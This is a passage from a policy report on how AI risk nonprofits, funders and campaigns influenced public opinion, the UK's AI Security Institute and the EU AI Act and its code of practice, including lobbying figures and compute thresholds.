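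The point about selection is harder to answer. A donor who never sees a draft can still change the news by paying for more reporters on one subject, especially in newsrooms that are laying people off. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major cuts. In its appeal to donors on Manifund, a funding platform, Tarbell listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the problems it hoped to address. Treating that scepticism as a problem is an opinion about AI as well as about journalism, although the appeal doesn't show that any fellow had to share it.

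Tarbell also publishes the newsletter Transformer, in which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared the December bills in Congress. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the newsletter's main funder and says that funders have no part in editorial decisions. OpenAI has made similar promises about its media spending. It bought the technology talk show TBPN for a sum reportedly in the "low hundreds of millions", and Semafor quotes an OpenAI spokesman saying that the deal guarantees editorial independence. OpenAI also added $10 million, half of it in product credits, to a newsroom fellowship scheme, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026).

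### Campaigns, events and public opinion

Polls by campaigners find large majorities in favor of caution. FLI surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025, and 64% thought work on superhuman AI should stop, either permanently or until it was proven safe (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that does not follow, because a person can want more regulation and still want the United States to build superintelligence first.

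The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll presented 1,004 likely voters with pairs of opposing statements, according to the institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). The most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, won 83% support. Few people would defend the opposite, so the result is weak evidence of what voters would accept in a law.

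People can also agree with a warning without caring much about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below jobs and relationships. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of them from Seismic, concluded that messages about extinction had "not produced sustained mobilization". They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate the story to their own lives. Their message tests supported talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, which FLI's ads did three months later.

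Events and local grievances probably moved opinion more than the campaigns did. Fortune (2026) examines why Jacob Coxon's warning spread so widely in 2026 when earlier ones had not. When Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak about AI's dangers in May 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue and there was no backlash to help spread his warning. Three separate trackers showed a turning point in opinion in February 2026. FLI's ads started that month, but a campaign in five states could hardly have changed national opinion within weeks. The NBC exit poll in November cannot separate the causes, because its question about AI and data centres combined fear of superintelligence with anger about local construction.

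### Whether talk of extinction distracts

The pause letter drew sharp criticism from researchers who study the harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs, credit and policing. They argued that it gave speculative dangers too much attention. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) sets out both sides. The critics say that concern about extinction takes money and officials' time from people who are suffering now, and that it benefits companies by making their products sound almost omnipotent. The other side replies that the two causes do not compete for a fixed amount of money and attention, and that both camps support many of the same rules. The dispute stems from a disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, since attention to it is wasted if it is practically impossible.

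*Nature*'s editors sided with the critics in 2023. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though the committee would not rule out catastrophe. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Pulitzer Center, another funder of AI journalism, treats "extinction narratives" as something big technology companies promote.

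In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of the charge, that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British. Each group read five news headlines with opening text about one subject: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

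The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The team registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would appear to succeed by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
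| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. The only result that supports the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The drop did not recur in the larger Study 3. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

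The experiments are evidence against the claim that a scary headline makes readers worry less about other things. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, since each participant saw five headlines once. Participants were paid through the website Prolific, and the samples were balanced by gender and ideology but not fully representative. Participants could also rate one worry higher without rating another lower, whereas a committee chair has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. No survey of newspaper readers can settle whether Congress will run out of attention for AI, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared.

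## Staffing a new state body in the UK

In November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, Britain founded an institute to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. Some of its first advisers, partners and staff came from AI risk nonprofits. A British prime minister can create such a body without a bill in Parliament, by announcing it, finding the money and placing it inside a department.

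Britain also had very few officials who understood the technology. The investor Ian Hogarth said that when he took charge of a new AI taskforce in June 2023, the science department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI. A handful of recruits could therefore change what the government knew. Rishi Sunak, prime minister since October 2022, was looking for a role for Britain in AI. Having left the EU, the country had no vote on the AI Act, but it had Google DeepMind in London and researchers in Oxford and Cambridge who had studied AI risk for years.

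### Groundwork from 2015 to 2022

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were both active before the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. They mainly did academic research, but they also responded to government consultations and trained people who later took policy jobs. GovAI grew out of the Oxford institute.

Cambridge students connected with the existential risk centre proposed an all-party parliamentary group for future generations, which began work around 2018. An all-party group is an informal club of MPs and peers that has no power over bills, and outsiders often run its office. This one gave researchers a regular way to meet politicians who cared about long-term risks, though few were ministers. Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded the Cambridge centre, sat on the House of Lords' 2021 committee on planning for extreme risks.

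The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, focused on government officials. It works on extreme risks, mainly from AI and biology, and usually produces short lists of actions a government department could take. In June 2021 it published *Future Proof*, written with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Boris Johnson's government published its National AI Strategy that September, and parts of the strategy resemble earlier proposals.

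| National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" | A central research subject in Oxford since before 2015 |
| Promises a "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI" | *Future Proof* asked the government to track AI progress. In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a plan for governments to monitor AI development |
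| Promises to evaluate technical expertise in government | *Future Proof* proposed a British version of TechCongress to bring in technical experts |

The first match is the strongest. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and "non-aligned" was a specialist term in 2021. Whoever drafted the sentence had read the field's work or spoken to someone in it. The other two are weaker, since any official writing about a fast-moving technology might promise to monitor it and hire experts. The strategy must also have been well advanced by the time Whittlestone and Clark's plan appeared.

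*Future Proof* had also asked the government to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence made the narrower promise that human political control of nuclear weapons would continue however it used AI.

These gains were modest. The strategy's sentence on long-term risk came with no legal duty and little money, and a small unit called the Office for AI was to coordinate an assessment. The sentence was probably most useful to officials who raised the subject later, because they could say the government already took it seriously.

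### The taskforce, month by month

In March 2023 the British government was still avoiding a new law on AI. In a white paper, it asked existing regulators to apply five general principles instead. The same month, it announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large models on which companies build many products.

In April the taskforce received £100 million. Its stated purpose was to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" and spread the use of safe and reliable models, so it was partly industrial policy. The government compared the taskforce to the one that had bought Covid vaccines. Hogarth, who was not yet involved, published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for companies to slow the race to "God-like AI".

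On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street. The statement they issued afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. All three executives signed the extinction statement six days later.

In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. He also said the three executives' companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. On 18 June the government appointed Hogarth to chair the taskforce. He had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, and agreed to give up holdings that conflicted with the job.

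Researchers from GovAI, CLTR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a paper in July on regulating what they called frontier AI. By September the Foundation Model Taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. The leading companies had meanwhile launched their own Frontier Model Forum, so the nonprofits cannot take sole credit for the word "frontier". But the new name fit a new purpose, and Hogarth's first progress report was mostly about testing models for dangerous abilities.

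That report listed four outside partners: ARC Evals, which became METR; the Center for AI Safety; Trail of Bits, a computer security firm; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help govern AI. The taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

In October Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute and said Britain would not "rush to regulate". The government also published a guide to good safety practice for companies. Its first item was "responsible capability scaling", under which a company decides in advance what safeguards it will need before its models reach a given level of ability. ARC Evals had been developing this idea, and Anthropic had adopted a "responsible scaling policy" in September. The distinctive phrase and ARC Evals'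 partnership with the taskforce make this one of the better-documented cases of a nonprofit's idea entering British policy.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. California's SB 53 later made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

### Who was advising Sunak

In September 2023 Politico Europe reported that people with ties to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's AI plans, and that the government, which had been promoting AI's benefits, had begun to talk about extinction. Critics feared that ministers would neglect the harm AI was already doing.

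Open Philanthropy had funded both the Center for AI Safety and Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano had long been close to the movement. Bristow and colleagues describe the general complaint that people worried about catastrophe are better organised than other AI researchers and better at "getting sympathetic people into influential positions". Those criticised dispute that they have more resources. Some researchers, including some outside the movement, also answer that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the advocates of prevention believe.

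That answer deals with whether the advice was good, but critics also asked who got to give it. A government with one specialist on its staff could hardly check what its new advisers told it, and many of them knew one another. Hogarth's best defence is that almost everyone who knew how to test a frontier model in 2023 worked either for the companies or in this small circle, so excluding the nonprofits would have left the government with only the companies to advise it.

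Other critics were more worried about the companies. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier by the campaign group The Citizens, looked at Matt Clifford, whom Sunak had chosen to help prepare the summit. Clifford was on leave from Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people found start-ups. It had raised £130 million the year before from investors including Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. This shows a business relationship with people whose industry the summit would discuss, but not that the relationship affected what Clifford did.

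### The summit and its scientific report

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the danger of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, but no law obliged them to. GovAI, CLTR, the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy were on the guest list. More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other signatories complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out the people AI affected most.

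The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the scientific evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts advised on the second edition, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The British institute runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

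Nonprofits help to write the report as well as review it. Of the 33 people credited with writing the second edition, roughly a quarter worked for groups concerned mainly with the risks of advanced AI, among them GovAI, CLTR, Apollo Research and the French group SaferAI. The writers also included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, a prominent sceptic of claims that superintelligence is imminent. Eighteen companies and thirty civil society organisations commented on drafts. The civil society organisations included LawAI and the Future Society, but also Mozilla, the Royal Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society.

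The writers had full control of the content, so a government could comment on a passage but not veto it. In return, the report makes no policy recommendations, and no government has to accept its conclusions. The report has influence because officials in many countries can cite the same document.

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most advanced AI, which is the agenda AI risk nonprofits prefer. They did so partly because a new United Nations panel was going to cover the wider field. The report attributes the change to "extensive consultation" but doesn't record who asked for it.

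### Who wanted an institute

Ministers had committed £100 million before they made safety the taskforce's main purpose, so Britain would very likely have had some kind of AI taskforce without any nonprofit's involvement. The taskforce's purpose changed between April and September.

Pressure for that change also came from outside the nonprofits. GPT-4 had come out in March, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in May to warn about AI, and the heads of three leading companies had then discussed existential threats with the prime minister in person. Sunak also had his own reason to choose safety, because Britain could host a meeting and build a testing laboratory even though it could not outspend the United States or China on AI.

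The companies found it acceptable to share models with an expert body that had no power to stop a release, while the EU was negotiating binding duties for them. A British institute probably could not have started so fast if it had needed to compel them.

Once the government had decided to act, the nonprofits supplied the people, testing methods and vocabulary for risk that it lacked. Without them, the institute would probably have started later and spent more of its money on supporting British companies. Their influence on its early work was therefore fairly strong, but their influence on its existence was much weaker. The case that they influenced the scientific report is weaker still, because Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, publicly called for an AI equivalent of the UN's climate panel a fortnight before the summit.

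### The institute under three prime ministers

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and soon shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects inherited from Sunak's government, but it kept the institute. Clifford, by then advising Labour, recommended in January 2025 that the government continue to support the institute and help it grow.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) describes the new emphasis on national security and crime. Jennings-Trace's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reports that the government insisted the institute's work "won't change" and announced a partnership with Anthropic at the same time. But Kyle said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change left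 the institute concentrating on the severe risks that the AI risk nonprofits cared about most, even though the loss of the word "safety" looked like a defeat for them.

The institute faced a harder test when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how he scattered responsibility for technology across government. He abolished the science and technology department, which housed the institute. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that parts of the department had yet to be placed elsewhere. But Burnham also brought the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, into the Cabinet, as *'Fantastic news' as Burnham brings Britain's AI minister into Cabinet* (Koopman, 2026) reported, and the institute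 continued testing models.

The institute's funding has grown. The 2025 Spending Review set aside £240 million for it, and in October 2026 the chancellor added £120 million, more than the taskforce's entire starting budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also promises £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for their models, so it will depend heavily on two of the companies whose products create the risk.

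The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from nonprofit laboratories, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, worked at GovAI and then led OpenAI's governance team. She also became the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ. This mix of backgrounds probably helps explain why the institute has lasted. Security officials have their own reasons to want it, and even a minister with no interest in superintelligence would want to know whether a model could help someone attack a hospital.

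Politico reported in spring 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test their models before release. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these early tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They add that safety nonprofits around the world now use the institute's testing tools and that ten other countries have founded similar bodies.

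The companies can still withdraw. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute's way of working is under threat, because it relies on goodwill and has no legal power to make a company share a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November 2026 that the institute is not a regulator. If it judged a model dangerous and the developer disagreed, the developer would not have to act.

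### The bill that never came

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative plans, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Kyle said in November that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and make the institute independent of ministers.

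Kyle never published a bill. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, opposed foreign rules on American AI companies, and the British government did not want to quarrel with it. Kyle then planned a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which was even more contentious, but he moved to another job in September 2025 before it was ready.

The incidents of 2026 revived the subject. That September ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that a month later they still could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a Cabinet Office announcement,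 which also offered to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

A week later, the government went further and tabled an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models or make the companies do so, and impose sanctions on those that refused. The bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such wide powers.

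Even on Smith's reading, this is not the law Labour promised. It treats AI developers as suppliers to essential services, not as makers of a dangerous product, and companies will not know what they must do until there have been further regulations and a consultation with industry. A month after the government tabled the amendment, the committee still considered access to models a gap.

The business secretary then ruled out a wider law in December. Officials fear that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report relayed by Constantin. The institute's voluntary access has thus become an argument against the law that would have guaranteed it. Days before the business secretary's decision, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm, but Britain already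 relies on a norm rather than a legal requirement.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether companies would accept those terms or leave depends on how much they value British customers. GovAI has some evidence on this, which Smith cites against regulation. It found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so the 7% cannot be the result of one. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU is a better guide to how many releases stricter rules might delay or prevent, although the EU also regulates privacy and competition in ways that could delay a release.

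## Amending the EU AI Act and writing its code of practice

The EU has binding rules on advanced models, while Britain has repeatedly delayed introducing its own. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, contained no rules for such models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and The Future Society, a small AI governance nonprofit, were among the groups that asked for them. Both later took part in the debate over the code of practice that tells companies how to comply.

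### Ways into an EU law

The Commission invites comments on its proposals. McCann FitzGerald's *Council Publishes Proposed Amendments to Draft AI Regulation* reports more than 300 responses on the AI Act, so one submission rarely changes much. A nonprofit has a better chance in the Council, where it can approach several ministries, because the government holding the rotating presidency redrafts the text using other governments' written comments. After Parliament votes on its own amendments, the final negotiations take place in closed meetings called trilogues, so outsiders have to make their case before these begin.

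After the law passes, European standards bodies write harmonised standards, which are technical rules that a company can follow to show that it complies. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act relies heavily on these standards. A code of practice serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models until standards are ready. Commission guidelines settle questions such as which companies the rules cover.

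### From exemption to duties

The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by purpose, so it had no clear place for a model that could write poems, software and legal letters. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares the later attempt to cover such models to fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency, first tried to leave general-purpose systems out of the AI Act. Its November 2021 draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an Article 52a under which selling or using such a system would not trigger any of the law's requirements.

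In March 2022, the month Max Tegmark testified to Parliament, the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) proposed the opposite of Slovenia's exemption, with three draft articles (4a, 4b and 4c) that would place duties on developers. France then took charge of the text. On 13 May it deleted the exemption and added its own Articles 4a to 4c, covering general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records.

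The matching numbers are weak evidence that France copied the Future of Life Institute (FLI), because FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), updated that May, mentions that France was already considering moving the Slovenian article to 4a. FLI itself took its definition of a general-purpose system almost word for word from the Slovenian draft, whose wording appears in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), and used it to cover the systems that Slovenia had wanted to leave out. FLI also acknowledged that Axel Voss, a German MEP, had suggested a version of its recommendation first.

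FLI mostly argued that if the law exempted the developers, small European firms that built products on American models would have to make those models safe themselves, which might be impossible. FLI credited this point to ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. The argument could appeal to MEPs with no interest in extinction risk. It also suited rights groups, and in June 2022 a researcher from FLI and one from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties jointly argued for regulation (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*).

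According to NEWS.am, which summarises a Politico report, FLI influenced some of the act's most controversial elements, and Google and Microsoft were on the losing side. The drafts support a more limited claim, that FLI had detailed wording ready before France changed course. Others did too, and several governments and MEPs already wanted the change.

### ChatGPT and the three governments

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council adopted its position, which was already largely settled. The position covered general-purpose systems but left the Commission to specify their duties later, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported. Parliament had six more months, and in June 2023 it voted to write duties for foundation models directly into the law.

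By then the demand for the act to cover general-purpose AI came from many sides, so Parliament might well have acted without FLI. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* introduces a brief that called for this because of the harm such AI could already do. More than 50 people and organisations backed the brief, which was co-written by Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of talk about extinction.

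The nonprofits disagreed on whether all general-purpose systems should have the same duties. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) argued that they should, and warned that separate classes would distort the market. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (September 2023) proposed three tiers. About ten providers of cutting-edge models would have had to meet every requirement, while more than 400 providers of generative AI systems would have had lighter duties. The paper suggested using the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of a model's tier until a better one was available.

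In November, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany did not want to burden their promising young developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Future of Life Institute replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that voluntary codes were "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation".

The Commission offered a compromise with tiers and codes of practice, and Spain, which then held the presidency, turned it into the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 28 November. A company could show that it met its legal duties by following an approved code; otherwise it would have to prove compliance another way. The three governments therefore got their codes, but companies also had binding duties. Negotiators reached a deal in December after a 36-hour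 session.

### What FLI asked for and what it got

FLI's 2022 articles can be set beside the law that the EU adopted two years later.

| FLI's proposal, 2022 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Duties for all general-purpose systems | Documentation duties for most general-purpose models; risk duties only for those with "systemic risk" |
| Assess foreseeable misuse, and reassess for new risks | Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents |
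| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, for systemic-risk models |
| Safety information for users and companies along the supply chain | Technical information for companies that build on the model |
| Registration in an EU database | Developers notify the Commission, which publishes a list of systemic-risk models |
| Assessment by an outside body before release | None |

FLI got the coverage it wanted but not the outside assessment, which it requested again in July 2023. The sponsors of California's SB 53 later failed to get the audits they wanted in a similar way. FLI also wanted developers to check who their customers were and how they used the model, but the final act does not require that. The act created an AI Office, as FLI had asked, but Parliament had wanted one too, and the negotiators put it inside the Commission instead of making it a separate agency.

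The structure of the rules ended up closer to The Future Society's plan than to FLI's. The act has tiers, treats models separately from the systems built on them, and sorts models by the computation used to train them. The Future Society published its plan two months before the compromise, early enough to have influenced it. But in between, President Biden's order had made a computing threshold familiar, and the Spanish draft used the same number as the order, 10^26 operations.

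### The threshold of 10^25

The final act lowered the training-compute threshold to 10^25 floating-point operations. A model trained with more computation than that is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. No public document appears to show who asked for the change.

Developers can estimate a language model's training computation with a simple rule: multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), and then by six. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

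6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

This model falls below the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the EU's risk duties would apply, but the total would still be below California's threshold of 10^26. About 3,200 H100 chips could perform 10^25 operations in three months.

A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a smaller model or adjust the threshold as technology changes. Spain's draft had a second threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The final act keeps that figure as one of the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model.

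### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The act gave companies broad duties but did not specify what a good risk assessment involved. In September 2024, the AI Office began organising work on a code of practice to provide that detail. It appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to run four working groups, three of which covered the risks of the most advanced models. More than 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest in taking part, and the office approved nearly 400 organisations.

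AI risk nonprofits had unusually direct access to the code of practice because some of their staff helped write it. The third draft, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, lists Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin nonprofit, among its authors. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Other authors, including Marietje Schaake, a former MEP who chaired the group on how companies govern risk, had no such ties.

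These experts also worked together elsewhere. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024), a study of which safeguards experts thought effective, came out in November 2024, on the day the AI Office published the code's first draft. The team included FLI and GovAI staff and Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of the code. According to the paper, the study began before he took that role and was unrelated to it. Even so, the overlap shows how few specialists the Commission had to choose from.

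Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the campaign group LobbyControl, argues that companies had better access than everyone else. The chairs held special workshops for model developers, and nearly half of the invited companies were American. Civil society groups attended crowded online meetings where they could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions beforehand for others to vote on. They did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google, by contrast, complained that developers were "heavily outweighed" by other participants.

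The Commission had also hired consultants to help run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while supporting the AI Office. Corporate Europe Observatory and others complained to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. People who dealt with the consultants said they organised meetings and summarised comments, which gave them some influence over what the chairs read but not over the text the chairs drafted.

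The companies gained another advantage near the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained that the Commission had shown the latest text only to a few American firms. Oueslati was speaking for one of the excluded participants, The Future Society, where he worked. Nemitz and Oueslati also explained that the companies had so much leverage because officials had come to measure the code's success by its signatures. Meta had announced in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign.

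Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and technical to follow. A fast, technical process favours groups with specialists, which include the AI companies and a handful of AI risk nonprofits.

### Lobbying by the numbers

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl add up what the tech industry declares about its lobbying in the EU's Transparency Register. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, puts the 2025 total at €151 million a year. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. FLI's figures come from Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*, which quotes FLI's register entry, and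 The Future Society's come from LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024).

| | Yearly spending on EU lobbying | Full-time-equivalent lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| Digital industry (2025) | €151 million | 890 |
| Meta alone (2025) | €10 million | |
| FLI (2024) | €446,619 | 3.25 |
| The Future Society (2023) | Not declared | 2 |

The industry spent about 340 times as much as FLI, whose total includes salaries and a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. The comparison exaggerates the gap on AI, since the €151 million covers 733 companies and associations that also lobby on privacy, competition and online platforms. The figures for nonprofits are also incomplete, because non-commercial groups no longer have to declare a budget. A later study put the technology sector's spending at €73 million in 2026. That figure is lower because, as Daniel Freund's *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026) explains,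 the study counted only organisations that spend more than €1 million a year.

FLI's record in Brussels fits the finding from the US that money alone predicts little about who wins. The Future Society had only two full-time-equivalent staff but held seven meetings with senior Commission officials, so small groups could get a hearing. Staff numbers mattered more in drafting the code, because participants had to comment on long documents at short notice. An anonymous nonprofit employee told Corporate Europe Observatory that the big technology firms had more policy staff than all civil society organisations combined.

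### The safety and security chapter

The chapter's central requirement is that developers write a safety framework of the kind ARC Evals had developed. The idea reached Brussels mainly through the companies that adopted it. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) quotes the chairs defending the third draft by pointing out that "many companies are already using" such frameworks.

The final chapter requires every signatory developing a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. AI risk nonprofits had worked on the first three for years. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluation of models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or its developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. FLI thus recovered part of what it had lost in the act, though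 only in a voluntary code.

Other parts became weaker between the second and third drafts. techUK (2025), a trade association, noted that the chairs had dropped separate performance indicators, which would have made it easier to judge whether a company was keeping its commitments. In the copyright chapter, a duty to investigate data bought from others became "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. An anonymous nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation far less fiercely than the copyright rules. That may help explain why more of the safety chapter survived.

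When the code came out, Dawn reported that EU officials denied industry pressure had weakened it. The best evidence against their denial is that Google and Microsoft asked governments, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to a list of optional risks, and the chairs did so in the third draft, though they gave a different reason for the change. The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated.

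### Whether rights groups lost out

The third draft made it optional for developers to assess risks to fundamental rights and risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, but still required them to assess loss of control. Rights groups protested that catastrophic risks had displaced harms people were already suffering. In a joint letter published by CDT, they argued that developers could now choose which of the optional risks to look for, and that the companies' own frameworks mostly ignored them.

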